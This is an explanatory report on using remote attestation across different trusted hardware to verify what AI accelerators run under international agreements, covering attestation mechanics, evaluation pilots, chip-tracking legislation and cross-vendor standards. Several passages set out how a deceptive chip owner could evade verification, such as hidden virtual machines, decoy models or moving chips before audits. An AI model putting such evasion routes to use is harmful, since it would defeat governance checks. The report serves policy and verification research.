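# Remote attestation across different trusted hardware as a way to verify what AI chips run

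## What remote attestation is and what it is asked to prove about AI chips

Remote attestation lets a device prove to a distant party what hardware it is and what software it has loaded. The device produces a report about itself, called evidence, and signs it with a key that its hardware protects. The other party checks the signature and the report's contents before relying on the device. A bank might use attestation to refuse transactions with a machine in an unknown state, and a network operator might use it to keep compromised laptops off the network. Cloud customers use it to confirm that a rented machine runs their code unaltered.

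AI policy researchers have also proposed using remote attestation to verify international agreements. States that agreed to limit some kinds of AI development would want to know what one another's AI accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, are computing. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification can give countries more confidence that others uphold shared safety commitments. Some of the hardware already exists, since NVIDIA has built attestation into its data-centre GPUs from the Hopper generation onwards. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list security features inside the chip as one of six possible layers of verification. They expect this layer to eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but warn that it poses severe security problems, including suppliers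 that one side does not trust.

### Isolation and attestation

The hardware behind remote attestation is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip that shields code and data from the machine's own operator. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists isolation and remote attestation as a TEE's two main properties.

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can read and rewrite everything inside them. AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE that isolates whole virtual machines, removes that ability. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and the hardware detects attempts to swap memory pages or replay old ones (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). The operator can still switch the virtual machine off or withhold resources from it.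 NVIDIA extends this isolation to the GPU by encrypting the link between processor and GPU and, on multi-GPU machines of its Blackwell generation, the links between GPUs (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

Designers of TEEs mostly had in mind an attacker who works through software. Rival states would face an owner who can take the hardware apart in a laboratory, which is harder to defend against.

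Isolation alone gives a remote party no evidence of which program is running or whether it is protected. The operator could run a customer's program without protection and claim otherwise, or run a different program under the same name. Attestation prevents such false claims by combining a record of what the hardware loaded with a signature from a key that only the hardware can use.

### Who does what

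The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a vendor-neutral architecture for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles that most later work uses. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The attestation verifier ("Verifier" in the IETF text) checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on that result, for example by releasing secret data or by accepting an owner's claim about its chips. The attestation verifier relies on an endorser, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for the device's ability to measure and sign honestly, and on a reference value provider to supply the values that approved software should produce.

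Evidence can reach the attestation verifier in two ways. The attester can send it directly and then show the result to any relying party, as a traveller shows a passport. Or it can give the raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the attestation verifier, as an employer sends an applicant's details for a background check. One organisation can hold several roles, so a relying party that doesn't trust someone else's attestation verifier can run its own.

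### One attestation, step by step

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a server with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

The work begins before anyone asks a question. As the virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the AMD chip hashes what goes into it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some data; a change to a single bit of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one. The security processor takes the memory pages one at a time and folds each into a running value:

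mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

Here H is the hash function SHA-384 and mᵢ is the value after page i. The last value is the measurement. Each step hashes the previous value, so loading the same pages in a different order gives a different measurement, as does loading them at different addresses.

When a relying party later wants proof, it sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the security processor, which copies it into a 64-byte field of a new report. The field can also carry the hash of a public encryption key, which lets the relying party open an encrypted channel and know that the channel ends inside the attested virtual machine rather than at an impostor.

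The security processor then adds the measurement, the firmware versions and various settings to the report, which is about a kilobyte long, and signs all of it with its attestation key. That key derives from the firmware version and from secrets that AMD fuses into each chip during manufacture, so each chip has its own key and gets a new one after a firmware update.

A signature proves little unless the attestation verifier can link the signing key to AMD, which it does through a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for the product family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip's key. The verifier follows these signatures up to the root and compares it with a copy it already holds, because a root fetched over the network could be forged. It also checks a list of revoked certificates. Nothing in this process checks the root of trust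 itself, so everyone has to assume that whoever controls it is honest. Who could fill that role among rivals is a separate question.

The verifier then checks the contents of the report. The nonce must be the one just sent, the firmware must be recent enough, and debugging, which would open the virtual machine to inspection, must be off. Most importantly, the measurement must equal the reference value. To obtain that value independently, someone has to build the approved software from source and get exactly the same bytes as the owner, and even a stray timestamp in one file would make the values differ.

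The GPU in the same server goes through similar steps, with different parts. Its certificate chain has five certificates and ends at NVIDIA's root. Its report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration, and the checking program compares these hashes with signed lists of reference values from an NVIDIA service. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the same sequence in Intel's older SGX design, except that a special protected program does the signing. The vendors use the same logic but different evidence formats.

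A fresh report, meaning one with a matching nonce, proves only that the device signed it after the challenge arrived. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values inside can be much older. On the AMD server, the measurement dates from launch, which may have been months ago. The device's state can also change a moment after it signs.

### A genuine chip, its software and its workload

People who propose attestation for AI agreements often treat three claims as one: that a chip is genuine, that it loaded particular software, and that it ran a particular workload. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

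The certificate chain is good evidence that a chip is genuine, as long as the manufacturer's keys and the chip's own keys have stayed secret. However, it does not always reveal which chip produced the attestation. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative signing key whose certificates omit the chip's identifier, and Intel's older scheme identified only a group of devices. An inspector who wants to count chips, rather than just confirm their manufacturer, would have to require attestation that identifies each chip.

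The claim about software depends on the measurement matching a reference value. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior": a program with a hidden back door still produces a valid measurement, and only someone who has examined the program can tell what its measurement means. The measurement is also limited to what is present at launch. In a typical SEV-SNP start, it covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and initial files, the kernel's settings and the processor's starting state. It leaves out files the machine reads from disk later, code it downloads, and anything that changes while it runs. A model's weights, the numbers that distinguish one model from another, are usually in files loaded after launch, which the measurement doesn't cover.

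A standard report contains no direct evidence of the workload. Developers can narrow this gap by having measured software check whatever it loads next. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services. Tinfoil's measured start-up program enforces a configuration file that the measurement also covers, fetches attestations from the attached GPUs, and appends the outcome to the signed report. A hash of the weights could be added to the evidence in the same way. The relying party then depends on the start-up program being correct as well as on the hardware.

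Proving something about the computation itself would require more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes verifiable "receipts" that record which data a set of chips processed and how, so that a reader could trace how a trained model or an output was produced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that TEE-based workload attestation still needs research and development before governments could depend on it for AI accelerators. One obstacle it names is that protected GPU computing does not extend to several GPUs at once. That is no longer true of Blackwell machines, but a system that joins a handful of GPUs is still far smaller than a training run on thousands.

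### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

An inspecting party starts from the owner's declaration of which workloads its accelerators ran, with enough data to check it, rather than from attestation reports. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations with thousands of AI chips would declare the clusters they own and what they use them for, including model weights, training data and code, through technology that keeps these confidential. Baker and colleagues call the owner the Prover and the inspecting party the Verifier, but the IETF uses "Verifier" for the service that checks evidence, so "inspected owner" and "inspecting party" are clearer.

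The inspecting party then has three questions.

- Accuracy: did the accelerators really perform the declared computation?
- Compliance: supposing the declaration is true, does the workload obey the rules? An owner might declare quite honestly that it is running a model that never received the required approval.
- Completeness: has the owner left anything out? This covers undeclared work on declared clusters, and also clusters that the owner has never mentioned.

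If the answers are all satisfactory, no large-scale use of chips can have broken the rules. But a cheating owner will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check. Few designs attempt every check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a device that hashes all traffic in and out of a data centre. The device is meant to expose undeclared work in a known cluster and to supply raw evidence for checks of accuracy. The paper leaves compliance to others and puts hidden clusters outside its scope.

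An example adapted from one by Gloria Z shows how much an attestation report can prove. An owner declares that a cluster of 10,000 GPUs only serves one approved model. The inspecting party challenges every server that the owner presents, and every report passes, showing that the chips are genuine and loaded the approved serving software.

Attestation partly supports the accuracy of a declaration. It shows that the right software was in place and, if that software also checks the hash of the weights, it identifies the model. To believe that a particular logged answer came from that model, the inspecting party must still trust the software's own records or repeat the computation elsewhere. A declaration also covers weeks or months, while each report shows only the server's state at the time of signing.

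To establish compliance, someone has to test the model against the rules and check the serving software for ways around them, which a chip cannot do. Attestation then shows that the servers loaded the version that passed this review.

The reports help least with proving completeness. The hypervisor on an attested server can start a second protected virtual machine that runs a different model without logging. The two machines are isolated and cannot detect each other, so the first one's report remains valid. Gloria Z considers a case in which one per cent of the cluster, 100 GPUs at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, does undeclared work. Together these GPUs perform 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months. A cluster that the owner never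 declared would send no reports at all.

An agreement would have to cover accelerators from several vendors, and the accelerators' owners have reasons to deceive one another. Can published protocols for attestation across different trusted hardware verify what those accelerators run, or only which devices are present and what software each one loaded?

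## Owners who do not trust one another

An agreement between rivals would have to work under mutual distrust. Here that means each party assumes the other will lie about its chips whenever it expects the lie to go unnoticed, and will exploit whatever an inspection reveals, for instance by copying a model.

A party that expects the other side to lie cannot rely on that side's word, or on any software, attestation verifier or vendor that side controls. The simplest remedy would be to let inspectors read everything in the data centres, but a party that expects its secrets to leak will refuse. Most attestation today is easier because only one side distrusts the other. For example, a company that checks its employees' laptops does not expect the employees to check its server.

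### Three cases of distrust

Mutual distrust is easier or harder to handle depending on who physically holds the chips, who can pressure the vendor, and what each side wants to hide.

| Parties | Who holds the chips | Who can pressure the vendor | What each side hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant and cloud operator | The operator | The operator to some extent, as a large buyer; the vendor's home government much more | The tenant hides its data and code; the operator has little to hide from the tenant |
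| AI developer and outside evaluator | The developer, or a cloud company that one of them pays | The developer, if it buys many chips or runs a cloud itself; the evaluator hardly at all | The developer hides model weights and code; the evaluator hides its test questions and sometimes its methods |
| Two rival states | The inspected state, or companies under its laws | Each state, over the vendors on its own territory | The inspected state hides models, data and the purpose of its clusters; the inspecting state hides what its intelligence services already know |

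Evaluators who test a model's abilities or safety need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then means little. *Position* (2025) argues that effective outside evaluation requires privacy for both the evaluator and the model's owner, and finds that current methods particularly neglect the evaluator's privacy.

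Companies in these situations can also use the law. A tenant can sue an operator that reads its data, or move to a competitor. Evaluators have long relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log test questions. But no court could order a rival state to hand over its records, so an inspecting state would depend much more on what the evidence proves.

### When the owner is the adversary

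Chipmakers designed commercial TEEs to protect the cloud customer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that a cloud operator can still read a customer's data or swap its program, but only with the hardware manufacturer's help. Customers can therefore rely on a TEE only as far as they trust the operator and the manufacturer not to collude.

For an ordinary tenant, that belief is reasonable. A chipmaker sells to many competing clouds and would lose far more from exposure than it could gain from one customer's data. The belief is much harder to justify when the inspected owner is a state, or a company that answers to one. If the United States inspects a Chinese cluster of NVIDIA chips, the vendor is on the inspecting side, and China has to worry about what else the chips might reveal. If China inspects an American cluster of the same chips, the owner and the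 vendor both answer to the US government. That government could press the vendor to vouch for false evidence, so China would get much weaker evidence from the chips than the United States would.

Isolation also works differently when the owner is being inspected. In the cloud, a tenant chooses the program, so it knows which measurement to expect, and the TEE keeps the operator out. An inspected owner is both operator and tenant, so the main outsider left for the TEE to exclude is the inspecting party. The isolation that protects a hospital's records in the cloud would protect an undeclared training run equally well.

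A tenant can also withhold its data until the report passes, so an operator that fails the check never receives it. An inspected owner already has the chips, the data and the model, so its server can keep working without sending a report. The inspecting party then has to judge whether the missing report is due to a fault or a violation. Commercial designs can let the operator switch a machine off because an operator that does so loses a paying customer. An owner with something to conceal might welcome a gap in the record, and it also has years to attack the chips.

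No government has yet had to solve these problems in a treaty. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). These commitments include no verification. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

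### Evaluations with secrets on both sides

The closest working examples of two-sided checking come from AI evaluation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a confidential evaluation that the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried out in 2024. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied a dataset. Both went over encrypted channels into a TEE on Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100. The trial used public material. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests.

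The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation, rather than how well the hardware resisted attack. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against mock versions of the model and data, and both organisations reviewed and approved it before it ran. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. NVIDIA's and Microsoft's services checked the attestation evidence. Anyone else could have run such a service, but the participants would then have had to trust whoever ran it.

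Two years later, a larger group including Google and OpenMined repeated the exercise with real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues described the design in detail.

The design has to take protection against a cloud operator and use it to protect two users of the same machine from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts a TEE running a short, public program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check that the TEE's measurement matches it, and only then send their balances.

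An evaluation is harder because the code can be as secret as the data. The developer may not want to show how its model runs, and the evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores the answers. But even secret code consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Each side can therefore hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list excludes any operation that could send data out of the TEE. A program inside the TEE checks the hidden code against the list and attests to the result.

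The full procedure then runs as follows.

1. One party starts the TEE and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the TEE off.
2. Each party requests signed evidence and checks it independently.
3. Each party uploads its code, blacked out where necessary, along with the model or the test questions.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
5. The TEE runs the evaluation and releases the results to whichever parties they agreed on.

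Each party can check the evidence itself, without relying on the other or on a central service. The reference values come from software that anyone can rebuild from public source code, so one honest person who rebuilds it and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The exception is the processor's lowest-level firmware, which is closed-source, so both parties have to trust the chip's vendor for it.

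The test model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on a server with one H100 and an Intel processor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with questions from the benchmark group MLCommons that no model had processed before. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, among other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

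The paper gives no scores, so its result is only that the procedure worked with assets both sides wanted to protect. It puts the computing overhead below 5 per cent, but that figure comes from an earlier NVIDIA publication and was not measured in the pilot.

The pilot also fell short of the design in ways that would matter a great deal to rivals. Google could not rewrite the model's code to use only open-source components in the time available, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud it was tested on, also used its own services to sign and verify the attestation report. A state inspecting its rival could not accept that arrangement, though AVERI reasonably could, since Google is a cooperative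 partner with a reputation to protect.

An evaluation also differs from an inspection in the owner's motives. Google had a reason to take part honestly because it wanted a credible result, whereas an owner under inspection may want to deceive its inspectors. The published procedure has no step for confirming that the uploaded weights belong to the model Google sells, and it does not cover Google's other servers. A deceptive owner could therefore submit a harmless model and run a different one elsewhere.

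### One vendor vouching for everyone

Outside such pilots, the vendor usually does the checking for everyone. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require GPU rental clouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring data-centre GPUs, which already covers more than 100,000 of them. The tool lets customers show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. The software was optional when NVIDIA first described it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

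According to NVIDIA's published account of the attestation, an open-source program on the owner's server collects signed measurements from each GPU, daily or on demand. The program sends them to an NVIDIA service, which returns a pass or a fail.

As with any standard attestation report, a pass covers the GPU, its firmware and its configuration, but not the workload. The program also collects data such as utilisation, power use, temperature and errors, but NVIDIA offers this data for managing a fleet, not as a way to identify what the chips compute. The data also comes from a machine the owner controls, and NVIDIA describes a signature only on the measurements. The attestation works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper, although Hopper GPUs can produce signed evidence.

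Voltgrid News reports an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that checks on a chip's location are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in, but not which building.

In the IETF's terms, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and the attestation verifier. This suits the US government, which wants to know about foreign owners and has legal power over the company that vouches for their chips. It would suit a mutual agreement much less well, because the requirement does not apply to American clouds, and even if it did, a foreign inspecting party would receive verdicts about American owners from an American company.

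### The Chip Security Act and the backdoor dispute

The US Congress may soon require location checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under that version (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips within a year of the bill becoming law, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them to a forbidden destination.

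The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Options include a chip that answers electronic signals in a way that reveals its location, on-site audits, and "company attestations", which are a company's own statements rather than signed evidence from a chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits. An owner who can predict an audit can move chips before the auditors arrive. This is a serious weakness because anyone writing a rule against smuggling has to assume that some owners are adversaries.

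The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Fleet Intelligence already offers a form of location checking, which lends his account some support but doesn't show that the checks would withstand an owner determined to defeat them.

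In November, lawmakers were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members also want in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are and would give inspectors no evidence of what those chips run.

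Chinese officials regard such features as a threat. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and warned that hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely.

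Attestation cannot settle this dispute, because a chip would still pass if NVIDIA had put a backdoor in the approved firmware. Trask and colleagues argue that closed firmware is the same for every user of the hardware, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one victim. That argument helps a tenant who fears the operator but does little for a state that fears the vendor, especially when the vendor makes a separate chip for that state's market. A Chinese owner with this worry would rather use chips from a Chinese vendor, but an American inspecting party would have just as much reason to doubt that vendor's certificates.

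## Why chips from different vendors cannot check one another directly

When an agreement covers chips from several vendors, the inspecting party may doubt a foreign vendor's certificates, and its programs may also be unable to read the attestation evidence.

Engineers call a mix of different hardware heterogeneous. For attestation, two devices are heterogeneous when one cannot check the other's evidence without a new key, new code, or a new decision about how much to trust that evidence. These three requirements correspond to three layers of incompatibility: the roots of trust, the evidence formats and protocols, and the guarantees behind the evidence.

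Differences in isolation matter much less. Karanjai, Collier and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decentralized Translator of Trust* that isolation is local to each device, so two devices can cooperate even if they isolate programs quite differently. The problem arises when one device has to prove to the other that its isolation is real.

### Three layers of incompatibility

AMD's and NVIDIA's certificates lead to different roots. A program that holds only AMD's root can check the math of an NVIDIA GPU's signature, but it cannot tell whether the signing key belongs to a real GPU. An engineer could add NVIDIA's root to the program's list in a few minutes, but deciding whether to trust NVIDIA is harder.

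For the same reason, two owners with identical hardware can still be unable to verify each other's servers. Karanjai and colleagues note that an organisation can run its own attestation service, with its own root of trust, for all its devices. Suppose companies A and B buy the same servers with the same TEE. Each registers its servers' public keys with its own service and configures its servers to accept verification only from that service. When one of A's servers sends a report to one of B's, B's server forwards the report to B's service. That service rejects it because it has no record of the key, even though the chip is genuine and the format is readable.

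B could import A's list of keys, but it would depend on A to register only keys that sit inside real chips. If A were dishonest, it could register a key that it keeps on an ordinary computer and use that key to sign any report. Rival states that set up national roots because they refused to rely on a foreign vendor would face the same problem, even if they bought the same chips.

The second layer consists of formats and protocols. AMD's report contains one launch measurement, whereas NVIDIA's contains 64 records, and the attestation verifier needs separate code to read each. There can also be more formats than chip designs, because cloud companies wrap the hardware's evidence in their own formats. For example, Trustee, an open-source attestation verifier, treats two TEEs for virtual machines, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, as four platforms, because each looks different on a bare server than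 on Microsoft's cloud (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, *TrustMee*, 2026).

Each added evidence format also makes the attestation verifier easier to attack. The code that reads evidence often runs with the verifier's full privileges and relies on large, error-prone libraries, so a flaw in the code for one platform can compromise the results for all of them. This is a particular problem in an inspection, where the party that supplies the evidence may want the verifier to fail.

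The third layer is the hardest to see because vendors use the same words for different guarantees. *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture* (Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2023), an IETF document on managing software inside TEEs, warns that "not all TEEs are the same". Security properties differ between vendors, and one vendor may sell several TEEs with different properties for different markets.

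Guarantees can differ even when the chip is the same. *SoK* (2025), a study of protected virtual machines in public clouds, examined Google Cloud's service based on AMD SEV-SNP. The virtual machine started with Google's own closed-source firmware. Customers could compare the firmware's measurement only with a reference value from Google, so they still had to trust Google, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. A customer who builds the firmware from public source code can conclude much more from a report with the same fields from the same AMD chip.

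### How the work grows with each new type

One remedy is to make every device able to check every other kind of device. Karanjai and colleagues reject this because the work grows too quickly. If a system contains k types of TEE, each type needs code for the k − 1 others, so the whole system needs

k(k − 1)

one-way implementations. They are one-way because code that lets an AMD machine check NVIDIA evidence does not help an NVIDIA machine check AMD evidence. Five types need 5 × 4 = 20 implementations, and ten types need 90.

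Adding a device type also means updating every device already in use. A sixth type requires ten new implementations, five on the new devices and one on each of the five existing types. If the checking code is part of the measured software, the update changes the measurement, so someone has to review the new version and issue new reference values.

A common translator reduces the work to k implementations. It converts each kind of evidence into one shared form, so every device needs only one component to read it. Five types then need five converters, and adding a sixth type takes one more converter and no change to the existing devices. Karanjai and colleagues propose such a translator, DHTee, which runs on a blockchain.

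The formula fits machines that exchange secrets during a joint computation and have to check one another first. It fits an inspection less well, because a GPU in an inspected cluster doesn't need to check the inspecting party's GPUs. Each inspecting party needs one attestation verifier that can read all k formats. Two states with five formats between them would need ten implementations if each wrote its own, or five if they shared a translator. Saving five implementations would hardly justify relying on a translator that the other side might influence. The main obstacles for two rivals are therefore the roots and the guarantees rather than the amount of code.

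The value of k depends on what counts as a type. A cloud company's wrapper needs new code, so it counts as a full type. A second root for a familiar TEE only requires adding another key to the list, which takes almost no engineering work but may be politically impossible.

Vendors currently avoid much of this work by letting each company check its own chips. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, checks evidence from Intel processors itself but forwards evidence from an attached NVIDIA GPU to NVIDIA's service. It then includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns only an error. This dependence matters little to a business that trusts both companies, but a rival state would have to worry that NVIDIA could block the results by switching off a server.

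### What is public about attestation on accelerators

Attestation on accelerators usually relies on the manufacturer. *BOLT* (2025) describes a general procedure in which the accelerator's secure storage contains the private key, and the manufacturer holds and manages the matching public key. Vendors differ mainly in what the evidence covers and how much of it an outsider can check.

NVIDIA's system is the most mature TEE platform aimed at AI, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The evidence from a Hopper GPU covers its firmware and configuration. NVIDIA controls the root, the reference values and the list of revoked certificates. Outsiders can use NVIDIA's software to check evidence from GPUs, and from the NVSwitch chips that connect them, either locally or through a remote service. But most of the firmware is closed, so even a local check confirms little more than that NVIDIA approved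 the firmware.

Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the system from patents, open-source drivers and tests on an H100, but could not settle some basic points. According to a conference talk, one of the GPU's security processors produces the attestation, but according to NVIDIA's patents, a different one does. In protected mode, the GPU hid most of its control registers from the host machine, but 1,042 fields still returned values. No public document explains what each register does, and Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain why these fields needed to stay visible. These gaps don't show that the design is insecure, but they mean a foreign government would have to take much of it on trust.

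Customers also cannot verify how the GPUs are connected in the newer Blackwell machines, and this gap matters more for inspections. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight B300 GPUs. The server's host can divide the GPUs into protected groups of one, two, four or eight, and the GPUs in a group exchange data through NVSwitch chips. A customer can verify the processor's evidence and each GPU's report, and can see whether the connections are healthy. The customer cannot verify Fabric Manager, the host program that sets up the groups, or the routing tables that determine where traffic between GPUs can go. A cloud customer has to trust the operator for these, and an inspecting party would have to take the owner's word for how the GPUs are connected.

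With Google's TPUs, by contrast, one company designs the accelerator, runs the data centre and checks the evidence. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs models on TPUs to answer requests from users' devices. It uses protections introduced with the sixth TPU generation, Trillium. Attestation covers the software from the first code that anyone can change up to the operating system. It relies on Titan, Google's security chip, which holds keys installed at the factory. An internal Google service compares the result with internal reference values and, if they match, gives the server a secret key. Other parts of the system deal only with servers that hold such a key.

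A user's device checks the first server it contacts, which runs in an AMD TEE, but relies on Google's internal checks for the TPUs behind that server. Google publishes hashes of the service's programs in a public ledger. It also had consultants spend 100 person-days reviewing the design, including the TPU platform but not the AMD-based one (NCC Group, 2025). As of November 2025, Google still only planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases, so outsiders could not independently verify what a particular TPU had loaded.

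Google now plans to sell protected TPU computing through the TPU 8tx, which Vahdat (2026) announced on 9 November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the system as coming soon and describes it as being for "secure and confidential inference", which means running finished models. The page does not explain what the chip will measure or who will be able to check the measurements. The TPU 8tx uses AMD host processors instead of Google's own Axion, probably because Google's audited software for protected computing runs only on x86 processors from Intel and AMD, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Evidence for a whole server would then depend on both AMD's root of trust and whatever root Google uses for the TPU.

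AMD's processors have one of the best-documented TEEs, SEV-SNP, but an SEV-SNP report gives no evidence about an Instinct accelerator, AMD's rival to NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, in the same server. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists commercial TEEs from AMD, Intel, IBM, Arm and Amazon, but no accelerators.

Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 design for confidential computing on Graphcore's accelerators, called IPUs, and a 2022 design for NPUs, the broad class that includes Huawei's Ascend chips. They add that designers of such chips can generally change the hardware more freely than researchers who work with finished GPUs. However, these research designs don't show what the chips on sale can prove.

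Neither RAND's list nor Gu and colleagues' review establishes what an Instinct, Ascend or Graphcore chip measures, who holds its root, or whether outsiders can verify its evidence. The vendors may answer these questions elsewhere, and an inspecting party would need the answers before relying on such chips. The uncertainty about Ascend matters most for an agreement between the United States and China, because Ascend is an obvious replacement for NVIDIA's chips in a Chinese data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that accelerators without adequate security may have to be replaced before on-chip verification can work.

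### What the standards solve

Standards bodies have made good progress on the second layer, formats and protocols. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT), published as RFC 9711, is a standard container for statements about a device, called claims, each with a name and a value. The Conceptual Messages Wrapper, RFC 9999, is a common wrapper for the evidence, endorsements and reference values that the parties to an attestation exchange.

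Vendors already use EATs. NVIDIA returns an overall token for each request, with a separate token for each GPU or switch. Intel also issues EATs, with a different set of claims for each of its two TEEs, SGX and TDX, and for the TPM, a separate security chip found in many computers. A single program can open tokens from both companies, check the signatures and find the nonce.

These tokens, however, contain the attestation verifier's verdict, not the device's original evidence. The GPU still produces evidence in NVIDIA's format, and checking it requires NVIDIA-specific code. The standard immediately helps a relying party that accepts the vendor's verdict, but a party that wants to check the evidence itself, as a rival state would, still has most of the work to do.

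A related draft format, the EAT Attestation Result, goes further and expresses the verifier's judgement in common categories, but particular machines still need their own profiles to specify the exact claims. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, define one for Intel TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA wrote the draft together. Other combinations of processor TEE, GPU vendor and cloud would need further profiles. Companies with a shared commercial interest can write those together, but rivals may find it harder.

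Two other standards cover the connection between the processor and the accelerator inside a single machine. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) specifies how a processor requests a device's certificates and measurements and how the two establish encryption keys. On an H100, NVIDIA's driver in the protected virtual machine and a processor on the GPU use SPDM to establish a master secret. They then derive 44 keys from it for the different kinds of traffic between them.

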